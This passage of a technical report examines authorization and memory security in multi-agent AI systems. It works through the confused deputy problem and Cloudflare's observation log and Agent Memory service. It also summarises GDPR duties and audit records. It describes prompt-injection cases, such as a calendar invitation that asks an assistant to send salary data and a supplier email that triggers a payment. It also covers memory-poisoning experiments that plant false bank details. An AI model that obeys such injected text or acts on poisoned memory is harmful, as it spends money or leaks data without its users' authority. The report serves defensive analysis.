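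Ibrahim and Li measured how much time the extra checks take. They generated artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, in 13 scenarios of increasing size, and ran 1,000 operations in each. In the largest, with 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds. Compared with runs on the same data without agents, the median was up to 32% higher and the mean up to 120% higher, which suggests that a minority of checks in the larger graphs were slow. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the runs with agents also wrote new delegations while the baseline runs only performed checks.

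These figures suggest that checking a chain of delegation is fast enough for interactive use. The experiment included no attacks, so the figures don't measure whether the framework stops them. A fuller check would also examine where a request's contents came from. Surapani and colleagues expect it to take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, which could slow a task with hundreds of tool calls.

### The confused deputy

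In 1988 Norm Hardy described what he called the confused deputy, a program that holds authority from several parties and uses the wrong party's. Someone asks the program to do something they don't have permission to do, and the program does it with authority it received for another purpose.

Suppose a temporary worker at the firm may order stationery costing up to 100 dollars.

1. The worker asks the purchasing agent for a 400-dollar chair.
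2. The purchasing agent tells the payment sub-agent to order the chair, but not who asked for it.
3. The payment sub-agent submits the order with the firm's authority.
4. The Gatekeeper finds an approved supplier and an amount below 500 dollars, and accepts the order.
5. The supplier receives a valid order and ships the chair.

No check compared the order with the worker's own limit, because the information needed was lost at the second step. Surapani and colleagues call this the transitive delegation problem. Each agent summarises the task for the next, and the final request identifies the program that sent it but not the person the program is acting for.

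Capabilities are the classic remedy. If the worker's request came with a capability to buy 100 dollars of stationery, and the payment sub-agent had no other way to pay, it could not buy the chair. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that uses capabilities all the way from the human to the tool. Doing so would be hard in an agent that serves many people, because it would have to keep each person's capabilities separate while a language model reads all of their requests.

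Language models make the problem worse than it was for the programs of 1988. A programmer can inspect the fixed rules by which an ordinary program chooses which authority to use, but a model's choice depends on the text it has read and can vary between runs. The request may also come from a document that the agent opened.

### Prompt injection as borrowed authority

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, in which the agent acts on text from Layer 4 with authority from Layer 0. The agent has permission to read an email but not to follow instructions in it. If the model follows one anyway, the attacker acts with the user's authority without having any of their own. Because the possible damage depends on what the agent is permitted to do at that moment, a crude message can do as much harm as a sophisticated one.

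They illustrate the defence with a hypothetical case:

1. A user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings. The system grants permission to read that week's calendar and nothing else.
2. The assistant reads the calendar. One invitation asks it to send the user's salary information to an outside address.
3. The system labels the text of the invitation as untrusted.
4. The model obeys the text and asks the personnel system for the salary. A checkpoint refuses, because the personnel system lies outside the grant and the request derives from untrusted text.
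5. The model tries to email the outside address. The checkpoint refuses again, because the user did not grant permission to send anything.
6. The system records the refusals, and the user can later confirm them or allow the action once.

Neither refusal depends on recognising the invitation as malicious. The defence works well here because summarising meetings requires no power to send or buy anything.

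The purchasing agent is harder to protect because its job includes both reading suppliers' emails and paying suppliers. Suppose an employee asks only for a summary of open invoices, and an approved supplier has emailed that a 450-dollar invoice is overdue and the agent should pay it at once. The purchasing agent passes this to the payment sub-agent. The Gatekeeper allows the payment because the supplier is on the list and the amount is within the limit, even though no one at the firm asked for it. A grant that covered only reading for this task would have prevented the payment, provided that the grant reached the Gatekeeper.

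Surapani and colleagues recommend requiring an agent that has read untrusted material to get fresh authorisation before it writes, sends or pays. An agent that reads supplier emails all day could then have to ask for approval for nearly every order. A firm might instead exempt small orders that match an employee's recorded request.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish more precisely between information that helps an agent make a permitted choice and information that would change what it may do. The agent can use a trusted directory to find the address of a recipient the user has already approved. If a document contains an instruction to copy in someone else, following it would require a new permission, which only a person or procedure with the right authority can grant. In the purchasing example, the agent may take the price of paper from a supplier's email, but the email cannot authorise a payment.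 The system has to record which source each statement came from, and this becomes difficult once a model has combined several sources in one summary.

#### Why filters are insufficient

Developers can also train models to ignore instructions in untrusted text, or use software to filter such text out. Surapani and colleagues value both as a first line of defence, but point out that a failure rate of a few percent is too high for irreversible actions because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, an attacker who sent 50 emails would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

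Other defences limit what the model can do after it has read an attack. CaMeL, a research system that both surveys describe, makes its plan from the user's trusted request and processes outside data separately. An interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before any tool call, so text in an email can't add a step to the plan. This protection requires correct labels on the data and correct rules for releasing it.

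#### Sub-agents as a barrier and a route

Giving sub-agents narrow permissions can limit the harm from a prompt injection. In an example from Ibrahim and Li, a sub-agent that is only allowed to read documents opens one containing an instruction to push a company's code into production. The sub-agent can't comply because it has no access to the code. A separate coding agent could push the code, but only if the planning agent delegated that authority to it.

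The protection is weaker if the malicious text reaches the planning agent. The reading agent might include the instruction in its summary, and the planning agent might then decide that the task requires a code change and delegate the access for it. Ibrahim and Li allow the planning agent to issue such delegations when a task requires them, so every link in the chain would be valid and the injection could still succeed. Surapani and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a malicious instruction copied itself from one agent to the next like a computer worm.

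An instruction can also lie in an agent's stored memory and take effect in a later session.

#### Where to put the checkpoint

A checkpoint next to the model can detect which tool the model is trying to use, but it misses any call that a sub-agent makes by another route. One built into the email tool can check the recipient but has no access to the invitation that caused the message. The email service can refuse any request, but it may have no information about the request beyond a valid credential. In general, checkpoints close to the model have more information about the task, and those close to the resource are harder to bypass. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend using several at once.

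### When permitted actions add up

Attenuation restricts what each agent may do, but not what several agents do in total. Suppose the purchasing agent starts five payment sub-agents, one for each department, and gives each a copy of its $2,000 monthly limit. Each sub-agent tracks its spending in its own database and stops at $2,000. None has more authority than its parent, so the subset rule holds at every step, but together they can spend $10,000 a month.

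The firm meant to limit the five sub-agents' combined spending, but no sub-agent can check that sum from its own records. If every order passes through one payment Gatekeeper that keeps a shared total, the five can spend at most 2,000 dollars between them.

The counter must also handle orders that arrive at the same time. Suppose the total is 1,600 dollars and two sub-agents each want to spend 300. If both read the total before either order changes it, each calculates a new total of 1,900, which is within the limit. Both orders go through, and the firm spends 2,200. Zhou and Zhang require the counter to check the remaining amount and reserve part of it in one indivisible step. The first order then raises the total to 1,900 dollars, and the counter rejects the second.

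Timeouts are harder to handle because, if the payment service doesn't answer, the counter can't determine whether the firm has spent the reserved 300 dollars. Releasing the reservation could allow overspending, while holding it indefinitely could block useful orders. The duplicate-detection keys described earlier help only when the agent repeats the same request. If the agent instead makes a new plan and splits the order or chooses another supplier, the service would treat the result as a new operation.

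The firm could avoid the counter by giving each of the five sub-agents a 400-dollar limit, for a total of 2,000 dollars. But then no department could place a 480-dollar order, even in a month when the others bought nothing.

#### Combinations of information

Information is harder to count than money. Suppose the research sub-agent may read every supplier's quotes and email any approved supplier. It could email one supplier a competitor's confidential price and ask the supplier to beat it. Reading the quotes and sending the email are both permitted, but the firm never meant the sub-agent to combine them this way.

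A rule about sequences could stop this email by forbidding the agent to send one supplier's quotes to another. Rules about what someone could infer are harder to write. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that combines a person's calendar, location, emails and contacts, and works out a relationship that none of these sources disclosed alone. They compare this to a known weakness of statistical databases, where someone can discover a protected fact by asking several individually harmless questions. The usual database protections, such as adding random errors to the answers, don't transfer easily to an agent that draws on many different tools.

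They conclude that no mechanism in the work they reviewed limits an agent's total use of information to what its original task required. Such a limit would also conflict with the purpose of many agents, which people use to combine information from different places.

### What separate storage does and does not limit

Cloudflare gives each sub-agent its own database, and in Cloudflare OS each application has one too. A faulty research sub-agent therefore can't overwrite the payment sub-agent's records, and someone who takes control of one sub-agent doesn't automatically get the other's data.

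Separate storage does not limit what sub-agents do outside it. Five payment sub-agents with separate databases can still charge the same company card, and because of the separation, none of them can see the others' spending. Two sub-agents might also email the same supplier with contradictory orders. Separate storage also does not control what sub-agents tell each other, since the research sub-agent has to send its findings to the purchasing agent to be useful.

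Surapani and colleagues similarly point out that a sandbox can stop a program from deleting the host's files but can't determine whether an email serves the user's task. In Cloudflare OS, the Gatekeepers and the blocked network access limit outside actions, and separate databases could not replace these controls.

### Cloudflare's observation log

Cloudflare OS records every resource that its agents read. Jones and Carter explain that Cloudflare added this observation log after employees using the platform's first version began sharing their workspaces. The company knew which tools an agent could call but not which records it had seen, so it could not tell whether sharing the agent's work would expose something confidential.

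The log stays attached to the agent and to whatever it produces. Suppose an agent reads a confidential sales table and builds a live dashboard from it. When a colleague tries to open the dashboard, the Gatekeepers check whether that colleague may see the table. They make the same check when someone opens the workspace or talks to the agent.

A policy can also use the log to restrict what the agent does next. Once the agent has read sensitive data, the policy can prevent it from writing to certain places, inviting new collaborators, handing work to another agent or sending a request to an outside service. In the purchasing example, a policy could stop the research sub-agent from emailing any supplier after it had read a competitor's quote.

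This puts part of the provenance graph into a working product. Several weaknesses follow from the design as Jones and Carter describe it, although they are inferences and not reported failures:

- The log can record only reads that pass through the platform's controls. If an employee pastes part of a confidential contract into the conversation, no Gatekeeper has seen the agent read the contract.
- The log may also miss records that an agent reads through MCP servers, because of the limits of MCP described earlier.
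- Checking each source separately doesn't reveal what they disclose together. A colleague with access to both the calendar and the expense records would pass both checks, even if the agent had combined them to work out that someone was looking for another job.
- The policies that Jones and Carter describe respond to sensitive data, while an injected instruction often arrives in material that isn't sensitive at all. A supplier's ordinary email could still cause an unwanted purchase.
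- Users can export documents to services such as Google Drive. From then on, the other service's sharing rules decide who can read the copy.

The log may also block too much. It records what an agent has read rather than which facts it used, so an agent that read one confidential table could be blocked from sending an unrelated message. Research systems such as Fides, which Zhou and Zhang describe, label data as it moves through the agent and track whether it is trustworthy as well as confidential. Finer labels should reduce unnecessary blocks, but someone has to define how they change when a model combines or rewrites the data. Jones and Carter give no figures on how often the log prevents a leak or interrupts legitimate work.

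### What each mechanism depends on

Each of these mechanisms can give a strong guarantee within a limited area. The table combines the assumptions from Zhou and Zhang's survey, the evidence from Surapani and colleagues, and the results from Ibrahim and Li.

| Mechanism | What it can enforce | What it depends on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that holders can only narrow | No agent passes on more than it received | A suitable first scope; services that understand the conditions | Macaroons are in operational use; versions designed for agents are at most prototypes |
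| Ibrahim and Li's graph | Every permission leads back to an authorised person | A central trusted system; no route around the checkpoints | A proof, and speed tests on artificial data |
| Rules on tool calls | Refusal of forbidden tools, amounts or recipients | Accurate descriptions of what each tool does | Research systems for particular configurations |
| Information-flow control, such as CaMeL and Fides | Untrusted data cannot steer actions; private data cannot leave | Correct labels and release rules | Tested prototypes, within one organisation at most |
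| Shared budgets and histories, such as the system Bounded Agents | Refusal of combinations that exceed a session's limits | Adequate limits; decisions made one at a time | A formal result under those conditions |
| Sandboxes | Limits on files, network and processes | Separate checks on what the agent does through permitted services | Operational use with single agents |

Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements. The only requirement on which no family scored better than "partial" was limiting combined actions, by which they mainly mean combined information. Capabilities scored "complete" on attenuation, which means narrowing a permission when passing it on, but they found evidence of this only within single organisations. When two companies' agents work together, the receiving company often can't verify that the sender narrowed the permission, because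 the two companies share no vocabulary for describing tasks.

Products available today do less to narrow delegated authority than research suggests is possible. Surapani and colleagues used published documentation to examine Amazon Bedrock Agents, one of AWS's services for running agents. When one Bedrock agent calls another, the second works under permissions the operator gave to a role, rather than a narrower version of what the user delegated. They also examined MCP with its standard login system, which limits what a client may ask of a server but cannot narrow authority from one agent to the next. They gave both systems the lowest rating for attenuation and for limits on combined actions.

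An operator who wants those limits must therefore add them, and ordinary testing may not show that they are missing. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent can complete a run successfully without using its excessive permissions, and they propose tests that also examine what the agent could have done. The five payment sub-agents might spend a total of 900 dollars in a month of trials and appear to work correctly, even though their separate limits would have let them spend 10,000.

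## How stored memory shapes later actions

Suppose the purchasing agent receives a fraudulent email on 3 March saying that its paper supplier has changed banks. The agent mentions the change to the employee and saves the new account number. On 14 April the employee asks the agent to pay a 450-dollar invoice, and the agent uses the saved number. By then the email is no longer in the text the model reads, and the employee's request is ordinary, so a filter that looks for suspicious text during payment would find nothing.

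### Five kinds of stored state

How easily the firm can find and correct the false number depends on where the agent keeps it.

Conversation history is the record of every message. When it grows too long for the model to read at once, the framework replaces the older messages in the model's input with a summary, a step called compaction. Editable notes are short sections of the model's instructions that the model can rewrite. Pai and Reznykova's example has room for 2,000 tokens of "important facts", which the model sees on every turn. Extracted facts are single statements that a memory service picks out of conversations and returns on request. Saved tools are extensions that an agent writes for itself.

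The table assumes Cloudflare's products, and several entries are inferences from their design.

| Stored state | Who writes it | Who can read it | Who can correct it | Who can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The framework, after each turn | The model, by searching; the operator | Nobody in normal use; a later message can contradict an earlier one | The operator |
| Summaries | A model, during compaction | The model, on every turn; the operator | The operator, by having a model summarise the history again | The operator; the full history remains |
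| Editable notes | The model; the operator's code | The model, on every turn; the operator | The model or the operator | The model or the operator |
| Extracted facts | The memory service's models; the agent, if it has a tool for this | Every agent and program with access to that store | Nobody edits an entry; a newer one on the same topic replaces it in searches | The operator; the agent, if it has a tool for this |
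| Saved tools | The model | The model and the operator | Either, by replacing the code | The operator |

The employee and the supplier do not appear in the table. Their messages influence almost everything the agent stores, but these two people can inspect or correct the stored memory only if the operator builds a way to do it.

### From conversation to memory in Cloudflare's service

Cloudflare's *Agents that remember* (2026) announced Agent Memory, a managed service for extracted facts, on 17 April as a private beta. Cloudflare's *Agent Memory* (2026), the product's documentation, still gave that status in June, and a setup guide revised in late August tells readers that they need access first. The announcement describes five operations:

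- Ingest takes a conversation and extracts what seems worth keeping.
- Remember stores one stated item.
- Recall searches the store and returns an answer in plain language.
- List shows what the store contains.
- Forget marks a memory as no longer important or true. The documentation instead lists a delete operation, which removes the memory.

Ingestion usually happens during compaction or when the user stops typing. In Cloudflare's sample code, it starts ten seconds after the last message and goes through these steps:

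1. The service calculates an identifier for each message from its text, its session and a label for its author. If the agent sends the same conversation twice, the service creates no duplicates.
2. A model reads the conversation in chunks of about 10,000 characters and picks out items to keep. If there are nine or more messages, a further pass looks for concrete details such as names and prices.
3. The service compares each item with the conversation in eight checks, and accepts, corrects or drops it.
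4. A model classifies the item as a fact, an event, an instruction or a task. Facts and instructions also receive a topic.
5. The service stores the item alongside the original messages. If an older fact or instruction has the same topic, the new one supersedes it, so the old version stays in storage while searches return the new one.

The eight checks would not stop the false bank details, because they test whether the conversation supports the memory. In this case it does, since the agent told the employee that the supplier had changed banks. The false account number would then supersede the correct one because it is newer. Cloudflare describes no rule that gives an employee's statement priority over a stranger's.

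The service also loses much of the information about who said what. It accepts three labels for a message's author: system, user and assistant. A supplier's email must be submitted under one of these labels or left out. Cloudflare's sample code sends only the text written by the user and the assistant, not tool results, so if the agent read the email through a tool, the service would receive only the agent's own remark about it, labelled "assistant". The stored memory has a type, a session and two dates, but no field for its author.

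To recall a memory, the service runs five parallel searches for matching words, an exact topic, the original messages, similar meanings, and text resembling a hypothetical answer that a model has written. Exact topic matches count most, and newer results rank first in a tie. A model then writes a single answer from the best results. The service also returns the list of memories behind the answer, but Cloudflare's sample code passes only the answer to the agent's model. The purchasing agent would therefore receive a sentence containing an account number, with no indication that the number came from an email.

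The same sample code includes instructions for the agent's model to treat memories as "helpful context, not guaranteed truth" and to confirm important ones with the user before an irreversible action. These instructions are sensible, but nothing enforces them.

#### One profile for many agents and people

Cloudflare's Agent Memory stores memories in profiles. A profile can belong to one person or one agent, or a team can share it. According to Cloudflare, a search of one profile never returns memories from another. The documentation describes no finer permissions within a profile, so everyone whose agent can search a shared profile can use everything in it.

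Cloudflare's engineers share profiles so that one person's coding agent can use what a colleague's agent has learned. The company also connected the service to an agent that reviews code. Cloudflare reports that the most useful thing this agent learned was when not to comment, because it remembered which comments programmers had rejected for good reasons. The same mechanism would suppress a useful warning if a programmer had rejected it for a bad reason. In a shared profile, one person's mistake can affect the work of colleagues who took no part in the original conversation.

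### What summarising and forgetting leave behind

Compaction shortens what the model reads, but Think keeps the original messages in the agent's database, where the model can still search for them. Agent Memory also stores the original messages word for word and includes them in its searches. After one compaction, the false account number could exist in the conversation history, the summary, an extracted fact and Agent Memory's copy of the conversation.

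Deleting the extracted fact from Agent Memory also removes the source messages linked to it. The operator can also delete everything from one session, or a whole profile, which the service then marks for deletion. None of these operations deletes the agent's own conversation history, which is in a different database. Other copies may remain in model request logs, in the sub-agents' databases, and in any notes or tools the agent wrote using the number. Emails the agent sent are in the recipients' mailboxes.

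After an incomplete deletion, the service could also extract the false number again if the agent later sends the same conversation for ingestion. Cloudflare's sample code records how far it has read, which should prevent this in normal operation, but an operator who rebuilt the memory from old conversations would bring the number back.

Deleting a memory can also destroy evidence, because it removes the linked messages that show how the false number entered the store. The firm should export the memory and its source before deleting them. Replacing a memory instead preserves evidence, because the service keeps all the old versions.

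### Experiments with false memories

A false memory changes an agent's behaviour when the agent saves it, keeps it, finds it during a later task and acts on it. In memory poisoning, an attacker deliberately plants false or hostile entries. The attacker has to get an entry saved only once, whereas an ordinary prompt injection requires the attacker's text to be in the context when the model acts.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested an attack very similar to the bank-details example. They simulated a working week of 32 emails and calendar events for five memory systems, each running on four language models. They then sent one misleading message and later gave the agent a normal request to which the message was relevant. In one of the 16 scenarios, the message claimed that a colleague's email address had changed.

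The agents saved the misleading content about 98% of the time, and it altered their later actions in about 60% of cases. A memory system that stores past tasks as examples, rather than as facts to rely on, was the least affected, at 28% to 63% depending on the model.

Detection depended heavily on how the message was worded. A ChatGPT model asked to look for prompt injection flagged 85% of the messages that gave commands but only 6% of those that politely described a change. A specialised filter flagged none of either kind. Firms also receive genuine messages that politely describe a change, such as a notice that a supplier has changed banks.

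Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, ran a larger comparison with 1,227 cases and ten models. They divided the cases into single false entries, sets of harmless-looking entries that mislead only in combination, and dormant entries that affect only a particular later task. Without defences, the false memories produced the attacker's intended result in 63% of cases on average. GPT-5 had the highest rate, at 67%, and the older GPT-4o had the lowest, at 55%, so the more capable models were not clearly safer. False entries that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than those that came through the user.

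*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested two complete agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, and found an average attack success rate of about 50%. It counted an attack as successful if the attacker's chosen content got into memory, so its figure is not directly comparable with the other two. Agents that saved and searched memory more readily were easier to attack.

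Dash and colleagues also examined saved procedures, which are riskier than saved facts because the agent follows them step by step. In Hermes, an agent can turn a finished task into a reusable procedure without inspection, then revise it after each use. Any step that ran without an error counts as validated. If an attacker supplied one of those steps, later revisions build on it, and the agent may come to depend on it.

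These rates come from tests that researchers designed to study attacks, and they do not estimate how often firms lose money. An earlier study claimed that over 95% of injections succeeded, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes that study's settings as largely idealised. Torres and colleagues used an invented office and mostly small, inexpensive models. Even so, separate groups using different systems all found that a false entry often gets through when nobody checks it.

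### Defences at saving and at recall

Gao and colleagues compared defences on the same cases. The figures show how often the false memories still produced the attacker's intended result.

| Defence | All cases | Single entries | Combined entries | Dormant entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Giving less weight to unreliable sources in searches | 52% | 44% | 17% | 72% |
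| Filtering out unusual entries | 43% | 41% | 20% | 54% |
| Checking consistency before saving | 20% | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Asking a model to approve each entry | 18% | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Weighting, filtering and consistency checks together | 11% | 4% | 12% | 14% |

Labelling sources did little on its own except against combined entries, where it probably helped by keeping some of the pieces out of the results. Checks before saving were much more effective, but dormant entries were harder to stop because the checks examine an entry before anyone knows which task will use it. The combined defence reduced accuracy on clean tasks only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.8%.

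When Gao and colleagues removed a single false entry from the search results, 96% of the corrupted answers became correct. When several entries together had corrupted the answers, they had to remove the whole set, which corrected 89%. An operator investigating a real incident would first have to work out which entries were involved.

Torres and colleagues tested a defence that checks new memories against a checklist and screens them again when the agent retrieves them. With the strictest checklist, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on three models and 20% of the time on the fourth, a small version of Llama. The checklist had let through 77% of the false entries on that model, so most of the protection there came from the screen at retrieval. The attackers in the experiment did not know about the defence, and Torres and colleagues chose the weights in their scoring rules by intuition.

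One of their less strict policies shows how easily a rule can miss false bank details. A model scores each candidate memory from 0 to 1 on its origin, trustworthiness, type and future usefulness. The policy then calculates two numbers:

usefulness = 0.6 × future usefulness + 0.4 × trustworthiness

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The policy saves a memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. Suppose the model scores the bank details as essential (1.0) but untrustworthy (0), and classes them as contact information (0.1) from an untrusted email (0.2). Usefulness is 0.6 and vulnerability is 0.1 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.08, so the policy saves them. An instruction from the same sender would have a type score of 1.0 and a vulnerability of 0.8, so the policy would reject it. The policy guards against commands, so it misses this fraud, which needs only a false fact.

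In both studies, a language model, not a person, gave the approval. There is even less evidence for expiry, which Gao and colleagues leave to future work and Torres and colleagues didn't test. Deleting unconfirmed payment details after 30 days would have stopped the payment on 14 April, but not one on 20 March, and an attacker could send the email again.

### The false bank details

Several parties contributed to the false memory. A fraudster made the claim, the agent's model repeated it to the employee, and Cloudflare's models stored the remark as a fact. Because newer facts supersede older ones, the false account number then became the current one, although nobody at the firm had approved it.

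The employee and the operator could both have noticed the error. The employee saw the agent's remark on 3 March, probably among other news. The operator could have listed the profile at any time in the following six weeks and found the entry, but it would have appeared as a plausible sentence with no author. The real supplier was best placed to recognise the error but had no access to the memory.

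Most of the firm's controls would let the payment through, because it is within the policy's limits and an employee did ask for it. A consistency check might have flagged the conflict between the new number and the old one, but a genuine change of bank would cause the same conflict, so someone would still have to find out which number was correct.

The effective control is the firm's rule that only the office manager can approve a change to a supplier's bank details. To enforce it, the payment Gatekeeper must keep its own list of account numbers and pay only those accounts. If it checks the supplier's name but takes the account number from the agent's request, it will pay the false account stored in the agent's memory. The manager must also call the supplier on a phone number the firm already had, since the fraudulent email may well have supplied a new one.

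Kristopher Dunham, quoted in InfoQ's *Cloudflare Announces Agent Memory, a Managed Persistent Memory Service for AI Agents*, recommends storing critical facts explicitly with the `remember` operation instead of relying on automatic extraction. This makes a model less likely to garble a number, but it doesn't protect against a false one, because `remember` stores what the agent supplies. Facts that determine where money goes are safer in a register that the agent can read but not change.

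### How far the operator chose what the agent learned

An agent's memory can also be misleading without any attacker. Suppose the employee accepts express delivery three times during one hurried week in April. The agent saves "the office prefers express delivery" and pays 15 dollars extra on every paper order until October, although no one at the firm decided that it should.

Dash and colleagues distinguish four ways agents write to memory, and these leave the operator with different amounts of choice. The last column is an inference from their description.

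| What causes the save | What decides the content | What the operator chose |
|---|---|---|
| A direct instruction to save something | The instruction, whoever wrote it | Which sources the agent reads, and whether text from them can cause a save |
| A standing rule in the agent's instructions | The model's reading of the rule | The wording of the rule |
| Compaction | The summarising prompt and the model | Whether to use it, and sometimes the prompt |
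| The agent's recognition of a reusable procedure | The model's judgement | Whether the agent may save procedures, and who reviews them |

The operator doesn't normally choose the individual memory in any of these cases. A standing rule comes closest, but rules are often as vague as "save relevant information", and Dash and colleagues list that vagueness among the weaknesses attackers can use. With Agent Memory, the operator doesn't choose the models that extract the facts either, and Dunham notes that quality depends on models the developer does not control.

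The operator had some say in what happened. The firm decided to let suppliers' emails influence memory, to share one profile across the office and to let agents save memories without approval. It could have listed the memories each month and noticed the express deliveries. Published experiments have also made false memories foreseeable, so a firm would struggle to call one a freak event.

An operator can't realistically be expected to read every entry a busy agent stores, though, and a reviewer would probably accept "the office prefers express delivery" without checking it. The operator has a much clearer choice about what the agent may do based on a memory. Someone at the firm decided whether a recalled account number was enough to send a payment, or a recalled preference enough to spend 15 dollars more. The firm can make those decisions in advance, without predicting what the agent will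 learn. It seems fair to hold the operator most responsible for them, and to hold the host more responsible when its extraction turned a correct statement into a false one.

### Access and erasure under data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see, correct and in many cases erase the data that organisations hold about them. A company's bank account details usually fall outside the regulation, but an agent that reads email will also collect a lot of information about individuals. For example, a saleswoman at a paper supplier might write that she is ill and that a colleague will handle orders until June. If the agent stored this as a useful fact, it would hold information about her health.

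Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published guidance on AI agents on 18 February 2026. PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI* describes the 71-page document as a framework to help organisations comply, not an enforcement ruling. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office published a similar analysis earlier, according to Inside Privacy's *AI Agent*.

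Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* explains that, under the guidance, requests for access, correction or erasure can extend to agents' memories and logs. APD's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* adds that organisations must be able to locate personal information in prompts and other intermediate material. If the saleswoman asked what the firm held about her, it would need to search more than its customer records.

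Finding everything stored about a person would take some work on Cloudflare's platform. The recall operation bases its answer on the best matches, so it may miss some memories. The list operation can filter memories by session or type but not by person, and it shows only summaries, so the firm would have to open each relevant memory to read the full text. The firm would then have to search the agent's conversation history, notes, sub-agents and logs separately. NAVEX's *A closer look at Spain's agentic AI and data protection guidance* reports that the AEPD advises organisations to prepare for this by keeping a catalogue through which they can search, restrict and erase what agents store.

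Agent Memory has no documented operation for editing an entry, so to correct a fact, the firm would store a new version that supersedes the old one. The old version and the original message would remain until the firm deleted them. Keeping them may be useful as a record of the correction, but it does not satisfy a valid request for erasure.

The AEPD also wants organisations to set strict retention periods and to separate memories by purpose, case or user. *Digital Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke, also mentions separating the organisation's memory from each user's. Without such separation, an agent could use what it learned in one task for an unrelated purpose, for example by considering an employee's remark about a medical appointment when planning shifts. Cloudflare's namespaces and profiles allow this separation, but a firm that chose a single shared profile would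 lose it. The documented interface has no expiry dates, so to enforce a retention period a firm would have to write a program to find and delete old memories.

Logs help a firm reconstruct what an agent did, but the AEPD warns that excessive logs can hold too much personal data or amount to intrusive monitoring. It suggests that components such as language models should keep no logs, or retain no data, when an organisation uses them for several purposes. A firm that followed this advice would need to keep its own limited record of how important memories arose.

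The controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data, is mainly responsible for organising all this. In the example, the firm would normally be the controller, and a host that follows its instructions would be a processor. Iglesias writes in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that these roles need specific analysis when another company supplies the agent or the services it uses, and that the controller must document where data goes and which third parties receive it.

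The academic paper *From Rights to Runtime* proposes building these duties into the software. It recommends that memory be optional, limited and visible to the person concerned, and that erasing a memory also erase everything derived from it and produce a receipt. To erase the note about the saleswoman's illness in this way, the system would need a record of everything derived from the note. Agent Memory links a memory to its source messages, but its documentation describes no link to the emails, summaries and tools that an agent later produces from that memory.

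## How an action is traced to a person or company

On 12 May the purchasing agent ordered printer paper for 180 dollars. Suppose the paper arrives and nobody in the office remembers asking for it. The firm then has to establish which software placed the order, on whose authority, and why.

Each of these questions needs its own evidence. A digital signature can show which software sent a request, and a record of permissions shows whose authority it used. To explain why the agent ordered the paper, someone has to reconstruct the model's input, including memories the agent saved weeks earlier. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, check that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

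### What each party can see

The order passes through several companies' systems, and each company holds some of the information needed to trace it to a person or company. The entries below are inferences from where each part of the agent runs.

| Party | Which software acted | On whose authority | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's website | A request from the host's network; the agent service's name, if the request is signed | The customer account and payment details on the order | Nothing |
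| Host | The object that ran and the account it belongs to | The firm that holds the account | Model requests and tool calls that pass through its logged services |
| Firm (operator) | The agent and the sub-agent, if its logs separate them | The employee, if the logs include a name | The conversation, stored memory and tool results |
| Employee (user) | "The purchasing agent" | His or her own request, if there was one | Whatever the firm displays |

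The supplier has the least information for tracing an action. Websites have traditionally classified automated visitors by network address and user-agent string, a short text that identifies the program. PPC Land notes that senders can fake both. Even a genuine address reveals little about a hosted agent, because other customers' agents use the same network. A website could once link a device, an address and a browser to one person and build trust over time. Now many people may reach it through a single agent and look identical, according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*.

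Biometric Update's *Indicio* describes a hypothetical case from Michael Zureik, an adviser to Indicio, which sells digital identity credentials. A traveller gives her household's AI assistant the login for her frequent-flyer account so that it can watch fares, and the assistant later redeems 120,000 of her miles. Her husband may have asked about a flight, or someone may have hijacked the account, but the airline can confirm only that the miles were redeemed. If the assistant had its own key, the airline would know which agent acted, but not who gave the order.

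The same problem can arise inside a firm. 1Password, which makes a password manager, argues that if a log records only "the assistant" and no human, the firm has an anonymous proxy rather than a delegated identity. In a shared office, such a log would show that the purchasing agent ordered the paper, but not for whom.

### A record for one order

Suppose an employee called Maria asked for the paper and forgot. The firm would need at least eight pieces of information to link the order to her request.

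| Field | Entry for the order of 12 May | What the firm loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Maria, in a message at 10:02 | It cannot tell whose request the agent was carrying out |
| Operator | The firm, with its account number at the host | An outsider does not know which company to contact |
| Agent and version | The purchasing agent, with the code, instructions and model in use that day | Nobody can repeat the run or tell whether a later update fixed a fault |
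| Sub-agent | The payment sub-agent, started at 10:04 | It cannot tell which agent made a mistake |
| Permission used | Up to 200 dollars of paper, until noon | It cannot tell whether the agent broke its limit or the limit was too high |
| Memory read | "The office uses 80-gram paper", saved in March from a conversation | It cannot find the origin of a false fact or other orders that relied on it |
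| Approval | None; the policy required none below 500 dollars | It cannot tell an approved order from one that nobody checked |
| Outcome | The supplier's order number, 180 dollars charged, delivery on 14 May | It cannot tell a failed attempt from a purchase, or notice a duplicate |

These entries start out in different systems. The firm can connect them by creating one reference number when Maria's message arrives and attaching it to every model request, sub-agent and tool call that follows. The payment sub-agent would also send this number to the supplier as the order reference. Without a shared number, an investigator has to match entries by time, which becomes guesswork when several sub-agents place orders in the same minute.

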